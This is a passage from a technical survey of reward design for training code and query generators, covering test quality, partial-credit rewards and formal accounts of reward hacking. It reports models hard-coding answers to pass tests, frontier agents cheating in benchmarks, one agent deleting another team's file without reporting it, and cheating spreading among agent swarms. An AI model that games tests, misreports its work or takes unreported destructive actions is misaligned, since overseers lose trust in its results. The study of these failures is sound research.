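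HardTests has slightly lower precision than TACO for programs written by people. One likely reason is that excess running time causes 14.9 percent of the failures in people's programs, compared with 30.0 percent in the language models' programs.

### What training on better tests changed

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 5,000 problems with GRPO. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The two runs differed only in the tests. The table shows results on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems.

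| Training | Solved with one program | Solved with at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

With one program per problem, the model trained on HardTests solved about one more problem than the untrained model. With ten programs per problem, it solved 68 problems, compared with 59 before training and 60 after training on TACO's tests. This is promising, but it comes from one pair of runs and a small benchmark. HardTests also rejects fewer correct programs, so the result doesn't show that catching wrong programs caused the gain. By the estimates above, about a fifth of correct programs fail TACO's tests and so earn no reward.

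Other researchers train models to write tests, which requires a reward for the tests. *HARDTESTGEN* depends on human-written solutions, and trained test writers could be useful where there are none. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one model to write both programs and tests. A simple reward gives a test 1 if all the correct programs pass it. Its weakness is that a test so easy that every program passes it also earns full marks. The simple reward left two key error rates at 42.2 and 14.7 percent, and the full reward lowered them to 36.5 and 9.1 percent. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) instead rewards a test when it fails programs that contain deliberate errors. A test earns nothing if the failure comes from a broken set-up, such as a missing import, because a test that never ran properly would otherwise appear to catch every error.

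### Rewarding a share of the tests

Le and colleagues gave a reward of −0.3 to every program that ran but failed a test, regardless of how many it passed. A common alternative is to base the reward on the share of tests passed. As with queries, the argument for this partial credit is that a group can still contribute to training when none of its programs passes every test.

The shop's function shows how this can go wrong. Let D be program A without its last line, `return best`. D returns nothing and fails every test, though restoring that line would make it correct.

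| Program | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Share-of-tests reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, which starts from 0 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Hard-coded answers | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| D, which lacks its last line | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

If these three programs form a group, the all-or-nothing reward produces no update. The share-of-tests reward gives C and the hard-coded function an advantage of +0.71 each and gives D −1.41, so training moves the generator towards hard-coding and away from a nearly correct program.

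In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards while keeping everything else the same. They trained three models for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, and tested them on 403 problems. RLOO, in the second row, is similar to GRPO, but it uses the average reward of the other programs in the group as its baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation.

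| Model and method | One program: all-or-nothing | One program: share of tests | Best of 16: all-or-nothing | Best of 16: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| The same model, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

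Partial credit made the first model learn faster at the start, but the advantage faded. With one program per problem, the final results were about the same in three of the four comparisons, and partial credit did worse in the other. With 16 programs per problem, only one of which had to succeed, partial credit did worse in all four comparisons, by about two points, or seven to nine problems. Starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing after 256 steps didn't help either.

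Li and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct, so the updates from partly successful programs point in different directions and tend to cancel out. A shortage of different scores was not the cause, since 77.5 percent of the groups in which the programs' rewards differed at all had at least three distinct values.

*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes could work worse than rewarding it only for passing all of them. The paper attributes this to the number of easy tests. In 53 percent of TACO's problems, more than 90 percent of the tests were easy, meaning that Qwen3-8B's programs passed them over 80 percent of the time before training. If a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one, a program that passes only the easy tests earns 0.9, while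 one that passes the hard test but fails five easy ones earns 0.5.

Their method, VeRPO, gives test j the weight

wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / (N(ρⱼ) + δ)

where ρⱼ is the share of sampled programs that pass the test and N(ρⱼ) estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate. The constant α sets how strongly the reward favours hard tests, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the easy tests have a pass rate of 0.9, the hard test has a pass rate of 0.1, and α is 1, each easy test has a weight of about 0.05 and the hard one about 0.90. The program that passes only the easy tests then earns 0.41, and the one that solves the hard case earns 1.09.

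VeRPO adds this to an all-or-nothing reward, which preserves some of the incentive to write fully correct programs. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 8.83 points in the share of problems solved with one program. Li and colleagues had also tried giving harder tests more weight, without success, but they sorted the tests into three fixed levels of difficulty and didn't add an all-or-nothing reward. VeRPO recalculates the weights as the model improves and corrects for the number of similar tests. Any of these differences could explain its better result.

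*RefineRL* (2026) proposes a simpler formula, (k/n)², where k is the number of tests a program passes before its first failure and n is the total number of tests. This reward depends on the order of the tests. C would earn 0.56 with the order above but 0 if the test with refunds came first.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested whether partial credit discourages cheating in a coding environment, since an honest but imperfect program still receives some reward. Cheating became common slightly later when the reward was the share of tests passed, but the delay was not statistically significant, and the final level of cheating was nearly the same. The delay probably arose because partial credit raised the group's average reward, which reduced the advantage of the first cheating outputs.

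### Cheating in finished models

Models that learn to cheat for test rewards may also misbehave in other ways. An Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It gives this figure for 20 models, including these six:

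| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates describe behaviour but do not identify its cause in training. The models differ in size, data, rewards and safety training, and the benchmark does not compare two versions of one model trained with different rewards. The benchmark also covers more than programming tests. For example, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

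A model's situation can also change its behaviour a great deal without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. The experiments also tested agents on a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

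The measured rate of cheating also depends on how the tester detects it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

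## When a faulty reward leads to specification gaming

A program with hard-coded answers and a query that returns the right rows by luck both earn false positive reward, but most people would say only the program cheats. The technical terms for such cheating are specification gaming and reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the first as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described reward hacking in nearly the same way, as an easy solution that formally maximises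 the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent".

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the terms as synonyms and sorts cases by whether the fault lies in the reward itself or in a shortcut the environment leaves open, such as a software bug. These categories can overlap. The SVG model that shrank its canvas to one unit fits both, since a developer could blame the picture score or the renderer's settings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes gaming a reward from tampering with it. A program that passes weak tests games the reward, while one that edits the tests tampers with it.

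### Noise, overfitting and plain error

Amodei and colleagues distinguish a wrong objective, which leads to bad results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", from failures caused by too little data or poor learning. A query that names a column that doesn't exist is a plain error of the second kind, because it earns no reward and better learning would remove it.

Overfitting is harder to separate from specification gaming. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the target is the score on a limited sample and the real aim includes new cases. More data of the same kind reduces overfitting, and it also exposes buggy queries that pass by luck. Rai and colleagues found that 29.2 percent of their buggy queries passed on a database with 50 customers, 0.8 percent with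 500 and 0.24 percent with 5,000. Passing by luck therefore resembles overfitting. A query that hard-codes the answer is gaming in the full sense, because it passes on a database of any size.

Random label errors tend to average out as the data grow, but an annotator's habit, such as leaving out `DISTINCT`, does not. A generator that learns this habit satisfies the literal specification by matching the gold result, but gives users wrong counts. This meets Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, although few people would call it cheating.

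### Whether gaming requires intent

Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a mistake in the specification rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Someone who only wanted to test the algorithm could regard the flipped block as a success. GRPO makes above-average outputs more probable regardless of why they scored well, so gaming does not require a goal of deceiving anyone.

Intent matters more for predicting what a model will do in other settings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) therefore uses a separate term, situationally-aware reward hacking, for cases where a model uses knowledge of its training and supervision. Researchers can still measure cheating by behaviour alone. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a benchmark whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule.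 The paper applies theories from criminology to this behaviour without claiming that machines are offenders.

A practical criterion without intent is whether training made a behaviour more common because it earned reward, even though it fails the purpose. Three cases from structured outputs give different answers:

- **The lucky query.** One such query proves little. In Rai and colleagues' main run with the ordinary reward, the share of samples that passed only by luck fell from 10.4 to 7.5 percent, so training was removing them. On the hardest questions the share rose, which does meet the criterion.
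- **The medal-cities query.** Training reinforced a query that returned everything about an athlete. Kulkarni and Srikumar write that the model "tried to maximize the partial reward", but the reward formula and a group of two samples explain the result without any such aim.
- **The over-styled page.** Rangapur and colleagues explain that putting every line in bold would raise the formatting score if their reward had no penalty for it. They identified an opportunity for gaming, and they don't report a model that took it.

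### A formal definition of a hackable reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy objective, which is a measurable target that stands in for the purpose, with a "true" reward that captures the purpose exactly. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

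J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. Suppose a page has ten lines, two of them bold. The proxy is the share of the two bold lines that the output marks as bold, and the true reward is the share of all ten lines that the output styles correctly.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mark nothing | 0 | 0.8 |
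| Mark one of the bold lines | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mark every line | 1 | 0.2 |

Going from the first policy to the second raises both rewards, but going from the second to the third raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the generator could follow only the first two policies, the pair would be unhackable. Hackability therefore depends on which policies the generator can follow as well as on the rewards.

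Skalse and colleagues' main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that the set includes some policy and every slightly altered version of it. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies in the same order, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers the set of all policies and also the set of nearly optimal ones, so it still holds when bad policies are ignored.

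The condition is so strict because a generator can mix outputs. Suppose the proxy is the share of tests a program passes, and the true reward is 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. A generator that always crashes gets 0 on both, one that always passes nine tests of ten gets 0.9 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, and one that is always right gets 1 on both. The two rewards don't rank any two of these generators in opposite orders. But a generator that is right half the time and crashes otherwise averages 0.5 on both. The proxy ranks it below the one that always passes nine tests, while the true reward ranks it above. Any reward that gives partial credit for wrong outputs, such as Arctic's 0.1 for a query that merely runs, is hackable in this way relative to an all-or-nothing measure.

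The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text generation with a length limit satisfies this, because the final state contains the whole output. But a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible partial outputs, so the set of policies it can express contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such an infinite set that allows a non-trivial unhackable pair and another that doesn't. For a finite set of policies that behave differently, such a pair always exists.

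A more practical limitation is that the definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition even counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way.

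### Why results can improve before they get worse

Goodhart's law doesn't predict when a proxy will fail. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that uses more bleach when it cleans more, so bleach use is a fair measure of its work. Once the designer rewards it for using bleach, it pours the bleach down the drain. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured when this kind of failure begins in language models of the GPT-3 generation.

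Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and tracked the score from the large "gold" model. They did this either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

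R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. For instance, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

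Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. A larger language model did not over-optimise more, though the comparison covered only two sizes. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at the same KL distance.

The ten-line page can produce a similar rise and fall. Suppose a generator marks nothing in 50 percent of its outputs, one bold line in 49 percent and every line in 1 percent. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives these averages as the penalty weakens.

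| Weight of the penalty | Outputs with every line marked | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 12% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| No penalty | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

At first, most of the extra proxy reward comes from marking one bold line more often, which is an improvement. The bad output is too rare to matter until the penalty is weak.

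Gao and colleagues interpret their curve using an earlier classification of four ways in which Goodhart's law can operate:

- **Regressional:** the proxy contains random error, and optimisation partly selects for the error. This makes the true gain smaller than the proxy suggests, as with the translation metric whose errors accounted for half of an apparent improvement. With normally distributed error it can't make the true score fall.
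- **Extremal:** the outputs move outside the range in which the proxy was reliable. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to this. RIVAL's reward model failed in the same way when its translator began to make new kinds of mistakes.
- **Causal:** the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative.
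- **Adversarial:** the model actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for this and warned that the curves might break down for more capable ones.

They also calculated the effect of retraining the reward model along the way. If the constants stay the same, dividing the distance into k stages adds βd log k to the final gold score. The calculation helps explain why the first update improved RIVAL's subtitles, but not why the second made them worse.

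*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments are used as the true score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

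These curves describe learned preferences, and a reward computed by a fixed program need not follow them. When ReViSQL trained with an execution reward, its checker consistently refuted about a third of the rewarded queries over 300 steps. The fault in the reward persisted, but it did not lead to the growing divergence that Gao and colleagues observed.

### Rewards that are reliable only near the starting model

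Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy reward ends up with a lower true reward than the starting policy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the starting policy's own behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

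For the generator in the last table, the correlation is 0.36. Full optimisation lowers the true reward from 0.84 to 0.20, so this counts as hacking. If the generator had started by marking every line in 5 percent of its outputs and one line in another 45 percent, the correlation would have been −0.26. The reward would not count as a proxy, although optimising it would lead to the same bad policy. This is a weakness of the definition for developers who start with a poor model.

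Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement. Write π₀ for the starting policy, R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, and σ for the standard deviation of each under π₀. Then

(J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved. χ² measures distance and is very sensitive to outputs the starting policy rarely produced. If the starting policy marked every line 1 percent of the time and the trained generator always does, χ² is 99, while the KL divergence is only 4.6.

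The result requires that the new policy do nothing to which the starting policy gave zero probability. It also requires the developer to know r, which depends on a true reward that usually nobody can measure. The limit can also be negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, a larger reward model again supplied the true score. Training without a penalty lowered that score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true score for each method, so a developer without access to that score might do worse.

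The definitions disagree about some cases in structured outputs. Training a translator on MetricX alone made its BLEU score collapse, which is hacking under all of the definitions. CodeGemma's share of exactly right answers rose slightly, so its training involved no hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though the medal-cities query is a clear instance of specification gaming.

### What the rewards left unchecked

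The table groups six cases by what the reward did not check. It also distinguishes gaps between the reward and the evaluation measure from gaps between that measure and the purpose.

| Not checked | Case | Reward and measure | Measure and purpose | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested inputs | Query that counts orders instead of customers | Same, if both use one database | Differ | Rarer in the main run, more common on hard questions |
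| Excess content | Medal query that returns everything | Differ, because only the reward gave partial credit | Close | Reinforced during training |
| Excess content | Page with every line in bold | Differ on purpose, because only the reward has a penalty | Differ | Not reported |
| Wrong references | Query without a necessary `DISTINCT` | Same on uncorrected data | Differ | Proper use in 5 of 30 cases that needed it |
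| Quality never scored | Translation into the wrong language | Same, until the researchers repaired the measure | Differ | From 7.67% to 92.43% of outputs |
| Quality never scored | Correct query with an unnecessary join | Same | Differ | Untested in a language model |

In four of the six cases, the reward and the evaluation measure were the same, at least at first, and the measure itself didn't match the purpose. Aligning the reward with the evaluation gives no protection in these cases, and the test score won't show the damage. In the medal query, by contrast, the measure was sound, and the developers introduced the fault into the reward when they added partial credit.

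Both cases of excess content occur because the scores measure recall but not precision, so extra content doesn't lower either score. The remedy is to measure precision too, which Papicchio and colleagues illustrate with a question that asks only for players' names. A query that returns names and surnames has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.5.

Wrong references are harder to correct by changing the reward formula. *Reward Blindness* describes a reward that compares the structure of two queries as graphs without running them, but the reward still needs a gold query and would penalise a generator for departing from a faulty one. Poznanski and colleagues avoided the problem for page transcription by generating each page and its tests from the same HTML.

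### From a reward gap to gaming

A simple argument leads from a faulty reward to a badly behaved generator:

1. The reward gives high scores to some outputs that fail the purpose.
2. Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable.
3. Therefore, training will make those failing outputs common.

The first premise holds for nearly every reward described so far, and the second describes policy-gradient training in general. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because training can reinforce only outputs that the generator samples, compares those outputs with other samples, and changes parameters that many inputs share. Each of these facts adds a condition that must be met for the conclusion to hold.

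A faulty reward can lead to specification gaming only if the generator first produces the faulty output. Rai and colleagues wanted to study a model that reads saved answers from a table, but their model did so in none of 360 attempts. They had to add the behaviour to 35 of its 353 training examples before they could test whether rewards would make it more common. A shortage of samples also helps explain why training with TreeSim did not produce untranslated copies.

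This obstacle may weaken as models improve. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss. Skalse and colleagues warn that behaviour can change suddenly, so a long period without gaming is only limited reassurance.

The output must also score better than the alternatives once sampled for training to reinforce it. Reading the saved answers earned less reward on average than other attempts, so training made it rarer. Rai and colleagues point out that a more informative experiment would use questions the model can't answer honestly, so that the shortcut earns more reward.

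A flaw in the reward used by AgentTune, a toolkit for training agents, shows how gaming could earn more than answering honestly. On yes-or-no questions, an agent could add a condition that is always true to its query and answer "yes" every time. It earned 3.10 points when "yes" was right, the same as a correct honest answer, and lost 2 points when the answer was "no". Because the answer was "yes" for 314 of the 360 questions, this strategy averaged 2.45 points. If wrong honest answers also lost 2 points, an honest agent would have to be right more than 87 percent of the time to earn more. The maintainers have since fixed the reward.

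The reward for ordinary mistakes varies just as much. In Rai and colleagues' prepared queries, those that ignored invoice corrections passed on the original database 69.3 percent of the time, while those that averaged over items instead of orders passed 2.6 percent of the time. Training would soon discourage averaging over items, but ignoring corrections would earn more reward than an honest approach that succeeded on 60 percent of the same questions.

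Finally, the generator must be able to learn the behaviour, so the behaviour has to work across many inputs. The medal query was easy to learn because CodeGemma could reuse it and change only the athlete's name. A reward that is wrong at random has no such pattern to learn. A mistake that succeeds only when each customer happens to have placed one order is an intermediate case, since the generator may be unable to tell from the question when the mistake will be rewarded.

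The argument is strong when all three conditions hold, as they did for the translator trained with MetricX as the only reward. The translator already produced some text in the wrong language, this text could score slightly higher than a proper translation, and the same trick worked for almost any sentence. If one of the conditions fails, a reward gap can remain harmless for an entire training run.

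### When a different reward works better than the measure

In some experiments, training on a different reward improved the evaluation score more than training on the evaluation measure itself, so a reward gap is not always harmful. Song and colleagues got more documents with exactly the right XML tree by training with TreeSim than by training on the exact test. The trees in their dataset have 27 nodes on average, so a typical tree with one missing tag fails the exact test but still has a TreeSim of about 0.96. The difference was about six documents out of 760, so the evidence from this comparison is weak. Training on Node-chrF likewise gave slightly higher Content-BLEU than training on Content-BLEU.

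TreeSim is hackable relative to the exact test under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it gives partial credit. That definition compares how two rewards rank policies. Training also needs the reward to differ between the outputs that the generator currently samples, so a reward that is worse for ranking finished systems can still be better for improving one that is in training.

Laidlaw and colleagues report a more surprising example from a small simulated garden, where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. Training on the true reward gave a score of 8.54. Training on the faulty proxy gave 9.17 with a χ² penalty that kept the robot close to its original behaviour, but only 2.35 without the penalty.

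Using the measure itself as the reward doesn't guarantee improvement either, as the fall in chart scores in *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* showed.
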